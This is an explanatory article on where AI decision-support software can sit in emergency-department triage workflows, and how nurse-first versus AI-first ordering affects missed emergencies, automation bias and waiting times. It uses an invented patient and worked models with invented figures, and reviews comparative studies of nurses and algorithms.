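# Nurse-first and AI-first workflows in emergency triage, and how the order changes clinical risk

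## How emergency triage works and where a decision-support system can be placed

Triage is the rapid sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments need it because they often have more patients than free beds and doctors. According to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, a nurse often makes the triage decision, within minutes of the patient's arrival. The nurse gives each patient an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), which largely determines who goes straight to a treatment room and who waits.

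Some hospitals now also use a decision-support system, which is software that turns patient data into a suggested acuity level, a risk estimate or a warning. TriageGO and KATE are two examples. The software can produce its output before the nurse forms a judgment, while the nurse is forming it, or after the nurse has recorded it. The same nurse using the same algorithm may therefore send the same patient to different places, depending on when the output appears.

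### One patient, from the door to a bed

Mrs Alder, an invented patient, is 76. She has felt drained since the morning and is nauseous, but she has no chest pain. She takes a sulfonylurea (a tablet that lowers blood sugar) for diabetes and a beta blocker for blood pressure. She is having a heart attack, and neither she nor anyone else in the building knows it.

A clerk takes the patient's name and her complaint, "tired, feeling sick". The triage nurse then calls her over, asks how it started, looks at her colour and breathing, and measures her vital signs. Her heart rate is 94 beats a minute, she takes 18 breaths a minute, and her blood oxygen saturation is 95%. The nurse then has to choose a triage level.

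In the United States, a triage nurse would probably use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of American emergency departments use it. The nurse works through the index's four decision points in order.

At decision point A he checks whether Mrs Alder needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted breathing, defibrillation or a blood transfusion. Patients who do are assigned level 1. She is sitting up and talking, so he moves on.

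At decision point B, the nurse assesses risk by asking whether she is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. If she is any of these, she is assigned level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association warns in the handbook that cardiac patients may arrive with fatigue, nausea, vomiting or weakness instead of chest pain, and it asks nurses to pay close attention to women. If the nurse suspects a heart problem, he orders an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and an abnormal trace puts her at level 2. If he suspects a stomach upset, he moves on to the next question.

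At decision point C he predicts how many types of resource she will need before a doctor can admit, discharge or transfer her. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, and intravenous fluids count as another. A physical examination and oral medicines don't count. Patients who need no resources get level 5, those who need one get level 4, and those who need two or more get level 3. Mrs Alder will need blood tests and probably fluids, so he assigns her level 3.

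Decision point D checks that answer. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse consider moving the patient up to level 2. None of her readings crosses a limit. Her beta blocker may be holding her heart rate down, and the handbook tells nurses to allow for such drugs, but none of her recorded readings requires the nurse to do so, and she stays at level 3.

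Being assigned to level 3 is bad for this patient because level 3 patients wait longest. Patients at the top of the scale see a clinician within minutes, and those at the bottom often go to a separate fast stream. According to ACEP Now, 50 to 70% of all emergency patients are assigned to level 3.

A nurse can reassess a patient who is waiting. Under the ESI rules, an assigned level should change only if the patient's condition changes before she leaves the waiting area, and then only to a more urgent level, with a note in the record. It should not change after a physician has seen her. The Emergency Nurses Association also rejects preliminary levels given before an assessment, because they may cause significant under-triage. In practice, colleagues may press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full, which the handbook calls dangerous but not uncommon.

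Other countries use other scales. In the Manchester Triage System, the nurse picks a flowchart that matches the complaint and works down a list of warning signs. The first sign that applies sets a colour-coded priority. With the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, the nurse picks the complaint from a standard list and adjusts the level for findings such as vital signs and pain. Unlike ESI, both scales set a target time for seeing a physician at each level.

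The scales may also differ in which patients they place in the least urgent category, so an error rate measured under one scale may not hold under another. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three scales. According to Mirhaghi's *Comment on van Wegen et al.* (2025), it reported in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category as 6.3% for Manchester and 0.8% for ESI.

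### What a wrong level costs

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than her condition warrants, and over-triage means rating her as more urgent. Under-triage harms the patient, whose illness advances while she waits. Over-triage mostly harms other people, because a bed and a team go to someone who could have waited.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest count of these errors. It covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, between 2016 and 2020. A panel of five physicians and three nurses wrote rules for judging each acuity level by what happened to the patient afterwards. For instance, a level 3 patient who later received a lifesaving intervention or certain critical drugs counted as under-triaged. By these rules, nurses under-triaged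 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%.

The 3.3% looks small because few patients are critically ill. Nurses had given level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who received one of the most critical interventions. This percentage is the sensitivity of triage, the share of truly urgent patients who are rated urgent. About a third of these patients were rated in the middle or at the bottom of the scale.

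The Kaiser estimate that 32% of triage levels were inaccurate has limits. The departments used version 4 of the index, which the 2023 handbook replaces. The rules for judging accuracy also use hindsight and depend on what treatment the patient received. If Mrs Alder went home with a nausea tablet and nobody ever recognised her heart attack, she would have received no critical intervention, and the rules could count her as correctly triaged. The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, by Hinson and colleagues, reports on a Brazilian hospital where treating physicians scored each patient again at the end of the visit. By that measure, 16,426 of 96,071 visits, about 17%, had inaccurate levels. The under-triaged patients there had more admissions and more critical outcomes.

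*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined delays in care among 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies in the same hospitals. One was aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Earlier studies put mortality at 0.5 to 2% for each hour after onset when the tear is close to the heart. Doctors ordered the diagnostic scan 8.9 minutes later for under-triaged dissection patients than for correctly triaged ones, and drugs to slow the heart 17.6 minutes later. Transfer or admission for definitive care came 64 minutes later. For bleeding around the brain, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, but blood pressure drugs came 33.3 minutes later.

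For the heart attacks in the study, all of a type that shows on an ECG, the time to an ECG differed by less than a minute between triage levels. The Kaiser departments have a protocol under which triage nurses get a rapid ECG, and the median order came within five minutes of arrival whatever the level. A fixed rule that triggers a test, like this one, can make up for a wrong triage level.

Such a rule would catch Mrs Alder only if it covered tiredness and nausea. Nearly four in five of the Kaiser heart attack patients had chest pain. According to the editorial *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, the accepted standard is an ECG within ten minutes for anyone whose symptoms suggest reduced blood flow to the heart, but someone must first recognise that they do. In *Influence of Organisational-Level Factors on Delayed Door-to-Balloon Time*,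 45% of patients with this type of heart attack had been assigned triage level 3, 4 or 5, and nurses tended to assign low-severity levels to those with atypical symptoms. Among the 4,859 patients in *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction*, women more often had atypical symptoms and less urgent ratings than men, and waited a mean of 63 minutes for a physician, against 43 for men.

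In the 2023 Kaiser study, Sax and colleagues found that, after adjustment, women had a lower risk of under-triage than men, and patients over 80 had a lower risk than young adults. This seems to conflict with the heart attack studies, but both findings can be true because the Kaiser study pools every complaint, while the heart attack studies concern one illness that can look different in older women. Either way, Mrs Alder's diabetes tablets put her in a higher-risk group, since patients on insulin or a sulfonylurea had a 30% higher relative risk of under-triage.

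### Five places for the software

A hospital can place software to help with patients like her at several points between the door and the treatment room. The table shows the usual form of five designs, which real products may combine.

| Placement | Data available to the software | Who has already committed to a judgement | Who can change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pre-screening | The patient's own answers, perhaps her medical record; usually no vital signs | Nobody | The triage nurse, once she reaches him |
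| AI-first display | Complaint, vital signs and record, after the nurse has entered them | Nobody; the nurse has assessed her but not settled on a level | The triage nurse |
| Nurse-first cross-check | The same, sometimes with the nurse's provisional rating | The nurse, provisionally | The triage nurse, before the rating becomes final |
| Silent background monitor | The same, plus the final rating and any later readings | The nurse, with a level already in force | The nurse or colleague who receives the alert |
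| Automatic assignment | Complaint, vital signs and record | Nobody; the software issues the first rating | Whoever the hospital allows to override it |

With AI pre-screening, Mrs Alder answers questions on a tablet or phone before a nurse sees her. She selects "nausea" and "tiredness". A well-built questionnaire might include follow-up questions about jaw pain, breathlessness and diabetes, and move her to the front of the line for the nurse. A poor one might put her behind twenty other people. The nurse can correct that mistake only when he meets her, and the mistake delays that meeting. If the output is recorded as an ESI level, it is also the kind of rating before assessment that the handbook rejects.

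In an AI-first display, the nurse examines the patient and enters her complaint and vital signs, and the software then suggests a triage level before he has recorded his own. If he was leaning towards level 3 and the software suggests level 2, because her age, diabetes and medication together match those of past cardiac patients, he may stop and order an ECG. But if he had begun to wonder whether she had a heart problem and the software suggests level 4, he may dismiss the thought, and the record won't show that he had it.

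A nurse-first cross-check would preserve the nurse's own judgment. The nurse enters a provisional acuity rating before the screen shows the system's suggestion. If he enters 2 and the software returns 4, the disagreement is recorded and he has to resolve it. If he enters 3 and the software returns 2, he is prompted to look again, though he may be inclined to defend his rating. The design adds a step for every patient. It also fits awkwardly with the ESI rule that an assigned level should change only when the patient's condition does, so the hospital has to treat the provisional rating as a draft.

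The silent background monitor alerts the nurse only when its estimate differs enough from his rating. By the time any alert arrives, Mrs Alder is already in the waiting room at level 3, and staff must find her and act. If the alert threshold is low, nurses receive alerts all day, but if it is high, her somewhat raised risk may not trigger one. In a nurse-first cross-check, the nurse receives an output for every patient. With a monitor he usually receives nothing, and he cannot tell whether the software rated her as safe or lacked the data.

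Under automatic assignment, the nurse or an assistant collects the data and the software sets the level directly. If the algorithm is good at detecting heart problems like hers, she gets level 2 in seconds, even if a tired nurse would not have thought of it. Otherwise she gets level 3, and perhaps nobody has asked the question at decision point B. The nurse may be able to override the rating by entering a different final one, but he first needs a reason to question it.

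### Who judges first and who decides

Hospitals and vendors often describe their systems as keeping a "nurse in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify which of these designs they use. An AI-first display and a nurse-first cross-check both leave the final rating to the nurse, as does AI pre-screening if a nurse later assesses every patient. Automatic assignment with an override button could also be described this way.

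A hospital can choose the order of judgements separately from who has the authority to decide. It could ask the nurse for a rating, then run the software and adopt the more urgent of the two levels. The nurse would judge first but could not keep Mrs Alder at level 3 if the software rated her as more urgent. Alternatively, the hospital could show him the software's suggestion before he speaks to her and leave him free to ignore it. He would then have full authority to decide, but the suggestion may already have influenced his judgement.

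Reviews of the field tend to be unclear about whether the nurse or the system assesses the patient first. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) describes systems "assisting or replacing manual assessments", which distinguishes them by authority but doesn't specify the order. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues), a review of forty studies, describes the integration of such systems into nurses' workflow as still poorly defined.

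*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a paper on decision aids in general, distinguishes two workflows. In an AI-first workflow, a person receives a recommendation and accepts or rejects it. In a human-first workflow, the person must make a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. The distinction is useful for triage, but participants in the paper's experiments were members of the public judging house prices, so the results provide very little evidence about nurses.

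### Three ways a judgement can go wrong

Order matters because people do not weigh a suggestion and their own impression as two independent readings. Three terms describe what can happen instead.

Automation bias is following a wrong automated suggestion (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). In an error of commission, the nurse suspects that Mrs Alder has a heart problem but records triage level 4 because the screen shows level 4. An error of omission occurs if a background monitor gives no alert and he assumes that nothing is wrong, so he does not order the ECG he would have ordered without the software.

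Anchoring happens when the first judgement a person sees or makes influences their final one. It can happen without software. If the clerk has written "stomach bug" on the form, the nurse may ask about food and never about the patient's jaw or breathing. In an AI-first display, the software's number can become the anchor. A nurse-first cross-check removes that risk, but the nurse may then stick to his own provisional triage level of 3 when the software returns a correct 2. Le and colleagues call this problem under-reliance and cite research in which people rejected good advice after deciding first.

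Overconfidence is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy justifies. A nurse who feels 95% certain of each of his level 3 ratings but is right about 70% of the time is overconfident, even about the ratings he gets right. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies that put accuracy with the index at 59% overall and about 43% for decision point B, so there may be room for overconfidence. The second figure warrants some caution because it comes from a paper on machine learning for triage, one of whose authors also contributed to the handbook and works for Mednition, the company that sells KATE.

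Software can make a nurse more overconfident even when it doesn't change his rating. Suppose the nurse has level 3 in mind and types "nausea, probably gastroenteritis", and the system, which uses his text, also returns level 3. The match is only weak evidence that he is right, because his own guess went into the calculation, but he may well feel surer when he sends Mrs Alder to the waiting room.

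## A simple model of missed emergencies and waiting time under each order

Under either order, the nurse can give up a correct rating or keep a wrong one, which can leave an urgent patient in the waiting room. We can calculate which order leaves more urgent patients there if we know how often the nurse and the software miss different patients and what the nurse does when they disagree.

### Three groups of urgent patients

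Suppose triage had only two outcomes, urgent (levels 1 and 2) and everything else. Let B be the number of urgent patients whom the nurse and the software would each catch working alone. Let A be the number whom only the software would catch, and N the number whom only the nurse would catch. Both would miss the remaining urgent patients in either order.

Mrs Alder could belong to any of these groups. If the nurse leans towards level 3 and the software returns level 2, she is in group A. If he suspects a heart problem and the software returns level 4, she is in group N.

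The model assumes that a patient in B always ends up with an urgent rating, because nobody objects to it. Everything else depends on the disagreements. Let r be the share of group A for whom the nurse accepts the software's warning, and s the share of group N for whom he gives up his own correct rating. Then:

patients caught = B + rA + (1 − s)N

Ideally, r would be 1 and s would be 0. A nurse who sticks to his first rating has a low r, and one prone to automation bias has a high s. But trust in the software probably raises both, because a nurse who defers to it accepts more of its correct warnings and more of its false reassurance.

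Write r1 and s1 for the AI-first display, and r2 and s2 for the nurse-first cross-check. B is the same under both orders and cancels out, so the AI-first display catches more patients when:

A(r1 − r2) > N(s1 − s2)

The left side is the number of extra patients the nurse catches by accepting more warnings, and the right side is the number of extra patients he misses by abandoning more of his own correct ratings.

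*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures used in experiments, relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, that are almost the same as r and 1 − s. Both require the person's initial decision and exclude cases where it already matches the advice. A hospital with a nurse-first cross-check records an initial decision at every visit, but one with an AI-first display does not, so it would have to run a separate test to measure r or s.

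### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An emergency department has 10,000 visits, of which 500 are urgent. That 5% is not far from the share in one Spanish hospital, where *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (Selva‐Medrano, Laredo‐Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses put 4.1% of 493,211 visits in the top two levels of the Spanish triage scale.

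The nurse's sensitivity is 80% and the software's is 85%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the software is equally likely to miss an urgent patient whether or not the nurse does. Of the 500 urgent patients, both therefore catch 0.80 × 0.85 × 500 = 340. The software catches 85 that the nurse misses, the nurse catches 60 that the software misses, and both miss the remaining 15.

Suppose that under the nurse-first cross-check, the nurse accepts 60% of the AI's warnings about emergencies he would miss alone, and gives up 10% of his correct ratings when the AI disagrees. He catches 340 + 51 + 54 = 445 patients and misses 55. Suppose that under the AI-first display, he accepts 90% of those warnings but gives up half of his correct ratings when the AI disagrees. He catches 340 + 76.5 + 30 = 446.5 patients and misses 53.5, on average over many such periods.

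Both orders miss fewer emergencies than the nurse alone, who misses 100, or the software alone, which misses 75. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison, with the person or the AI working alone as the baseline and the best possible combination of their judgements as the upper benchmark.

The AI-first display leads by only 1.5 patients in 500, and small changes to the inputs reverse the result. The nurse-first cross-check would come out ahead if the nurse gave up 53% of his own correct ratings under the AI-first display instead of 50%, or if the software's sensitivity fell below about 84%. If the nurse's sensitivity were 66%, close to the figure for the most critical patients at Kaiser, and the software stayed at 85%, the AI-first display would lead by about 24 patients. Neither order is better in general. The stronger the nurse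 is relative to the software, the more the comparison favors having him commit to a rating first.

A gate is stricter: the software screens everyone and sends the nurse only the patients it flags. He never sees the 60 urgent patients whom only he would have caught, so s is 1. If he accepts 90% of the warnings about group A, the department misses 83.5 urgent patients. If he accepts only 60%, it misses 109, more than it would miss without the software. But a gate saves the nurse work. If the software also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 non-urgent patients, he sees 1,375 people instead of 10,000. Of the 8,625 he doesn't see, 75 are urgent, or one in 115.

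At the other extreme, the hospital can let either the nurse or the software escalate, so that each patient gets the more urgent of the two ratings. Then r is 1 and s is 0, and the department misses only the 15 urgent patients whom both overlook. But if the nurse and the software each wrongly escalate 10% of the non-urgent patients, independently of each other, false alarms rise from 950 for the nurse alone to 1,805. That is 855 more false alarms for 85 more urgent patients caught, or about ten for each. If the department is full, some of those 85 might still wait for a bed.

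The two advisory designs also produce false alarms. If the nurse treats wrong warnings the same as right ones, the nurse-first cross-check produces about 1,378 false alarms and the AI-first display about 1,292. A good nurse would reject wrong warnings more often than right ones, and the advantage of either order depends heavily on whether he can do so.

### When the nurse and the software miss the same patients

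The assumption that the nurse and the software make independent errors is optimistic. A heart attack without chest pain is hard for a nurse to recognise, and it may be hard for the software too, especially if the software reads the nurse's notes or its developers trained it on nurses' past ratings.

If the two sensitivities stay at 80% and 85% but the number of urgent patients that both the nurse and the software miss rises from 15 to 60, the groups become B = 385, A = 40 and N = 15. The table gives the number of urgent patients missed in each case.

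| Arrangement | r | s | Missed, 15 shared misses | Missed, 60 shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Software alone | 1 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| Nurse-first cross-check | 0.6 | 0.1 | 55 | 77.5 |
| AI-first display | 0.9 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 71.5 |
| Gate | 0.9 | 1 | 83.5 | 79 |
| Either can escalate | 1 | 0 | 15 | 60 |

Most of the benefit of a second opinion disappears. The nurse-first cross-check now misses slightly more patients than the software would alone. Letting either the nurse or the software escalate still misses the fewest, but it now misses 60. No rule for settling disagreements can reduce that number, because the nurse and the software both miss those patients.

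The correlation also changes the comparison between the orders. The difference between A and N depends only on the two sensitivities and stays at 25 patients, but the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.7. When one party is more accurate and the errors overlap, the weaker party catches few emergencies that the other misses. Here the nurse is the weaker party, so less is lost when he gives up his own ratings, and the AI-first display is ahead by six patients. If the software were weaker, the overlap would favour the nurse-first cross-check.

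To choose an order, a hospital therefore needs to know how many emergencies the nurse catches that the AI misses, and vice versa, as well as the sensitivity of each. Counting these cases requires the nurse and the AI to rate the same patients separately.

### What half a minute does to the queue

The model does not yet include time. In a nurse-first cross-check, the nurse enters a rating, reads the AI's and perhaps reconciles the two while other patients wait to be triaged.

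Consider one triage nurse who sees patients in the order they arrive. Twelve patients an hour arrive at random, and the time each assessment takes varies according to an exponential distribution, in which short assessments are common and a few are very long. This is an M/M/1 queue, the standard one-server model and the baseline in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), which concerns radiology images. The mean wait before triage is:

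mean wait = t × u / (1 − u)

Here t is the mean assessment time and u is the share of time the nurse is busy. If an assessment takes 4 minutes on average, 12 patients occupy the nurse for 48 minutes of each hour, so u is 0.8 and the mean wait is 16 minutes. At 4.5 minutes, u is 0.9 and the mean wait is 40.5 minutes. At 3.5 minutes, the mean wait is about 8 minutes. At 5 minutes, the nurse is busy the whole hour, and the queue grows for as long as patients keep arriving at that rate.

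Half a minute more per patient therefore adds over 24 minutes to the average wait. In the example with independent errors, the nurse and the software disagree about 1,855 of the 10,000 patients, so spending 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each disagreement would add an average of about half a minute per patient, even if the others took no longer. *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department* (Migdal, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports that nurses at an American hospital took about 25 seconds in total to ask five routine questions about vaccines, allergies and travel. These questions did not affect the acuity level, so a hospital could offset most of the added half-minute by moving them to a later stage.

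For urgent patients, the delay can matter more than the order of judgements. When the average assessment lengthens from 4 minutes to 4.5, the share of patients in this queue who wait more than half an hour for triage rises from 18% to 46%. If the 500 urgent patients arrive like everyone else, about 142 more of them wait that long. Switching the order changed the number of missed emergencies by 1.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger of delay, because for many conditions waiting half an hour is less dangerous than a wrong rating, and staff usually take a patient who looks very ill straight in.

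Real waits before triage are about this long. Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues (2026), in *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, examined 30,447 visits to a Jerusalem hospital and found a mean wait of 10.9 minutes for women and 10.3 for men. About three-quarters of patients reached the triage nurse within 15 minutes. Most facilities record the time of triage as the time of arrival, according to Houston, Sanchez and colleagues (2014) in *Waiting for Triage*, so many hospitals would not notice if these waits grew. Houston and colleagues posted an observer at the door of an American emergency department and found that in 15.4% of 50,576 visits, the patient did not go directly to triage or a bed.

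The waits above also depend on the assumption that assessment times vary, and each would halve if every assessment took exactly the same time. In the Spanish records, triage durations varied about as much as an exponential distribution implies, with a mean of 33.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 39.1 seconds at level IV. But a nurse cannot question and examine a patient in half a minute, so those figures probably cover only part of the assessment. Opening another triage desk with a second nurse at busy times would shorten the queue far more than any change to the screen.

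Software can also reorder the queue without excluding anyone from it. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled this for radiology, where software moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's list. Thompson and most of the other researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration. In their model, the mean wait for patients who have the disease is:

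sensitivity × wait of flagged patients + (1 − sensitivity) × wait of unflagged patients

Typical software saved patients with the disease about 36 minutes when a single radiologist, who took 10 minutes per reading on average, was busy 80% of the time. In a quiet clinic, it saved them only about 2 minutes.

The same reasoning applies to AI pre-screening in the invented department. Suppose the software flags 1,375 of the 10,000 patients, and the nurse finishes with the current patient before taking the next flagged one. At 4 minutes per assessment, flagged patients wait about 3.6 minutes and the others about 18, compared with 16 for everyone without the software. The average urgent patient waits just under 6 minutes. The 75 urgent patients whom the software misses wait two minutes longer than before, but the nurse still sees them. Using the software to order the line is much safer than using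 it to decide who sees the nurse, provided the nurse assesses everybody.

Reordering makes some patients wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly considered a single device and the patients with the disease it detects, and neglected delays to patients with other urgent conditions. If a triage department used software that recognised strokes very well, a patient with an aortic tear could wait behind every suspected stroke, including the false alarms.

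### A published simulation of nurses' reliance

The values of r and s above are guesses. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to put reliance on an empirical footing and to calculate how accurate a system must be before nurses can safely use it. His main equation for the error rate is:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

In this equation, A is the AI's accuracy, not the group of patients above. Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the advice. It is modeled as a linear function of the AI's accuracy, the nurse's years of experience and the complexity of the task, plus two terms that let the effect of accuracy vary with experience and with complexity.

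Tajima estimated the baseline and the effect of accuracy from nine data points from three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants. The participants were crowdworkers who used a computer's predictions to help them judge whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. In one experiment, their final answers agreed with the computer 64.2% of the time when its accuracy was 50%, and 66.4% of the time when its accuracy was 80%. Across all nine data points, reliance on the computer rose by only about 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in its accuracy.

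For a novice nurse on a highly complex task, the fitted equation gives a reliance of 0.671 + 0.301A, where A is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is 70% accurate, reliance is about 0.88 and the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. The error rate is 41% if the AI is 50% accurate and 9% if it is 90% accurate. The AI would need to be at least 89% accurate to keep this nurse's error rate under 10%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, 81% would be enough.

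These thresholds are weak evidence about triage. Tajima describes them as illustrative and calls the gap between crowdworkers and clinicians substantial. The nine points don't measure experience or complexity, so he chose the size of those effects, guided by earlier research. The finding that novices need better software is therefore largely an assumption of the model. The model also leaves out time pressure, which dominates work at a triage desk.

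How the experiments measured reliance is also a problem, because all nine points record how often the final answer agreed with the computer. Some participants would have given the same answer without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that this kind of agreement cannot reveal reliance. An experienced triage nurse who agrees with good software 90% of the time may not be relying on it at all.

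The main equation also assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. Tajima relaxed this in a second version, which adds the nurse's own errors:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

R is the nurse's reliance on the software, and p is the accuracy of the nurse's independent judgement. The novice rarely rejects the software's advice, so the software accuracy needed to keep the error rate under 10% rises only from 89% to 92% when p falls from 100% to 60%. The experienced nurse on a simple task overrides the software so often that, if p is 70% or less, even perfect software can't keep the error rate under 10%.

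This second version is the B, A, N model with r and s both set to R. The combined error rate is then a weighted average of the nurse's and the software's own error rates, so the two together can never do better than the better of the two alone. In the invented department, they would miss between 75 and 100 urgent patients, whatever the value of R. The nurse-first cross-check missed only 55 because the nurse accepted 60% of the good warnings while giving up only 10% of his own correct ratings. The benefit comes from the nurse's ability to tell good advice from bad, and a hospital that measures only how often nurses follow the software learns very little about that ability.

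In Tajima's third version, the nurse catches more of the wrong recommendations. When he halved the term for following wrong advice, the accuracy a novice needed for an error rate under 20% fell from 78% to 52%. None of the versions includes the order of judgements, so they cannot show which workflow is safer.

### What these models leave out

These models all count each missed patient as one error, whatever the diagnosis. A nurse-first cross-check and an AI-first display could miss the same number of patients and still differ greatly in deaths, if one missed mostly aortic tears and the other mostly kidney stones. The models also leave out later chances to catch a missed patient, such as a nurse checking on the waiting room or a rule that triggers an ECG regardless of triage level.

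They treat the nurse's own judgement as fixed, so the software can only confirm or overrule it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* explicitly assumes that the person can make their own prediction and consults the recommendation before deciding. This assumption may not hold with an AI-first display. If the suggestion anchors the nurse before he has questioned Mrs Alder, he may never form a correct rating that he could give up, and she moves from group N to the patients whom both he and the software miss.

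The values of r and s are unlikely to stay constant either. In the invented department, only 425 of the software's 1,375 warnings (about 31%) are right. After a few weeks of mostly wrong warnings, the nurse may accept fewer warnings of any kind, and r would fall under both orders. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice can measure s, but usually over a single session.

The queue and the error rates probably affect each other. Mostafa and El-Atawi (2025), in *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, found that nurses in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia made accurate decisions for 47.7% of patients on the evening shift, the busiest, and for 63.2% at night. Their sample was small and not random, and night patients may differ from evening patients. But if crowding does make nurses less accurate, an extra step meant to improve accuracy could lose some of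 that gain by lengthening the queue.

Finally, the models include ratings but not how confident the nurse is in them. A nurse who is more confident in a level 3 rating because the software agreed is less likely to recheck Mrs Alder's pulse twenty minutes later.

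## Studies that compare nurses and algorithms on the same patients

Software can be more accurate than triage nurses and still add little to their work if it misses the same patients. The choice of where to place the software in the workflow therefore depends less on average accuracy than on the urgent patients whom only the software would catch (group A in the model of missed emergencies) and those whom only the nurse would catch (group N).

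To count those patients, researchers have to report the disagreements and need some way of deciding who was right.

### Deciding who was right

The simplest method is to compare the software's ratings with the ones nurses gave. This counts every disagreement as a software error, even when the software's rating would have helped the patient, so the software can never score higher than the nurses. The method also rewards software for copying nurses' mistakes. According to *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), Black men in the Kaiser records had a 41% higher chance of under-triage than white women. Compared against those records, software that reproduced this pattern would score better than software that corrected it.

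Researchers can instead ask senior clinicians to rate each case again. They have more time than a triage nurse, but they usually read about patients instead of meeting them, and they also disagree with one another. In Lansiaux (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians in Lille rated 657 patients from transcripts and vital signs and initially disagreed about 155 of them.

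Later outcomes, such as intensive care or death, depend less on anyone's opinion of the patient, but they reflect both how urgent the patient's condition was and the effect of care. A patient with sepsis whom a nurse rates at level 2 gets antibiotics early and may recover on an ordinary ward, in which case her record looks like that of someone who could have waited.

### The pooled accuracy of triage models

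*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies published between 2010 and 2025. Only four, all of adult emergency patients, were similar enough to combine, and the software's combined AUC for predicting critical illness or deterioration was 0.874.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. For a random pair of patients, one who later became critically ill and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first a higher risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These models would order about 87 of 100 such pairs correctly. The four studies differed greatly from one another, though, and Ashour and colleagues estimate that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.80 and 0.92.

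Four studies compared the software directly with conventional triage, and the software's AUC was higher in all of them, by 0.065 to 0.120. Part of the difference may come from the rating scales. A five-level scale puts half or more of all patients at level 3 without ranking them, and the usual AUC calculation counts each tie as half right. A model that gives each patient a percentage has few ties. Its finer ranking is useful if the hospital uses it to order the level 3 queue, but most of that advantage disappears if the screen shows the nurse only a level from 1 to 5.

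A high AUC also doesn't show what level of risk the software should classify as urgent. The hospital has to choose that threshold, which determines how many emergencies the software misses and how many false alarms it raises. Ashour and colleagues modelled this trade-off for 10,000 emergency visits. In their scenarios, software-assisted triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalated 45 to 120 more patients. These projections rest on assumed rates of illness and assumed thresholds, and nobody has measured the differences in a hospital. Both numbers would change if nurses overrode some of the software's ratings.

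The review found that many studies also reported too little about calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens to patients. If a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of deterioration, about 10% of them should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well even if every risk it shows is half what it should be. That matters little if the software only sorts a list, but it matters a lot if a nurse reads "4%" before assessing the patient.

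### Nurses and a model predict admissions at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. During triage, nurses at six hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai Health System predicted whether the hospital would admit each patient, and a model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits made the same prediction. Across 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the nurses were correct for 81.6% of patients and the model for 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Of the patients the hospitals admitted, the nurses had identified 64.8% and the model 70.8%.

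The two accuracies look high mainly because most patients go home. The nurses' specificity of 85.7% and their other results imply that the hospitals admitted about a fifth of the patients, so predicting discharge for every patient would have been right about 80% of the time. The gap in sensitivity is more informative because it means the model identified about 550 more admissions than the nurses did.

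Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve its performance, which means that a nurse's yes or no did not usefully help the researchers find the cases where the model was wrong. The result does not show that group N was nearly empty or that the hospitals would have lost nothing by ignoring the nurses. Some nurses may still have been right in many of those cases, as long as others were wrong about as often when they disagreed with the model. A yes or no also leaves out how sure the nurse was and why.

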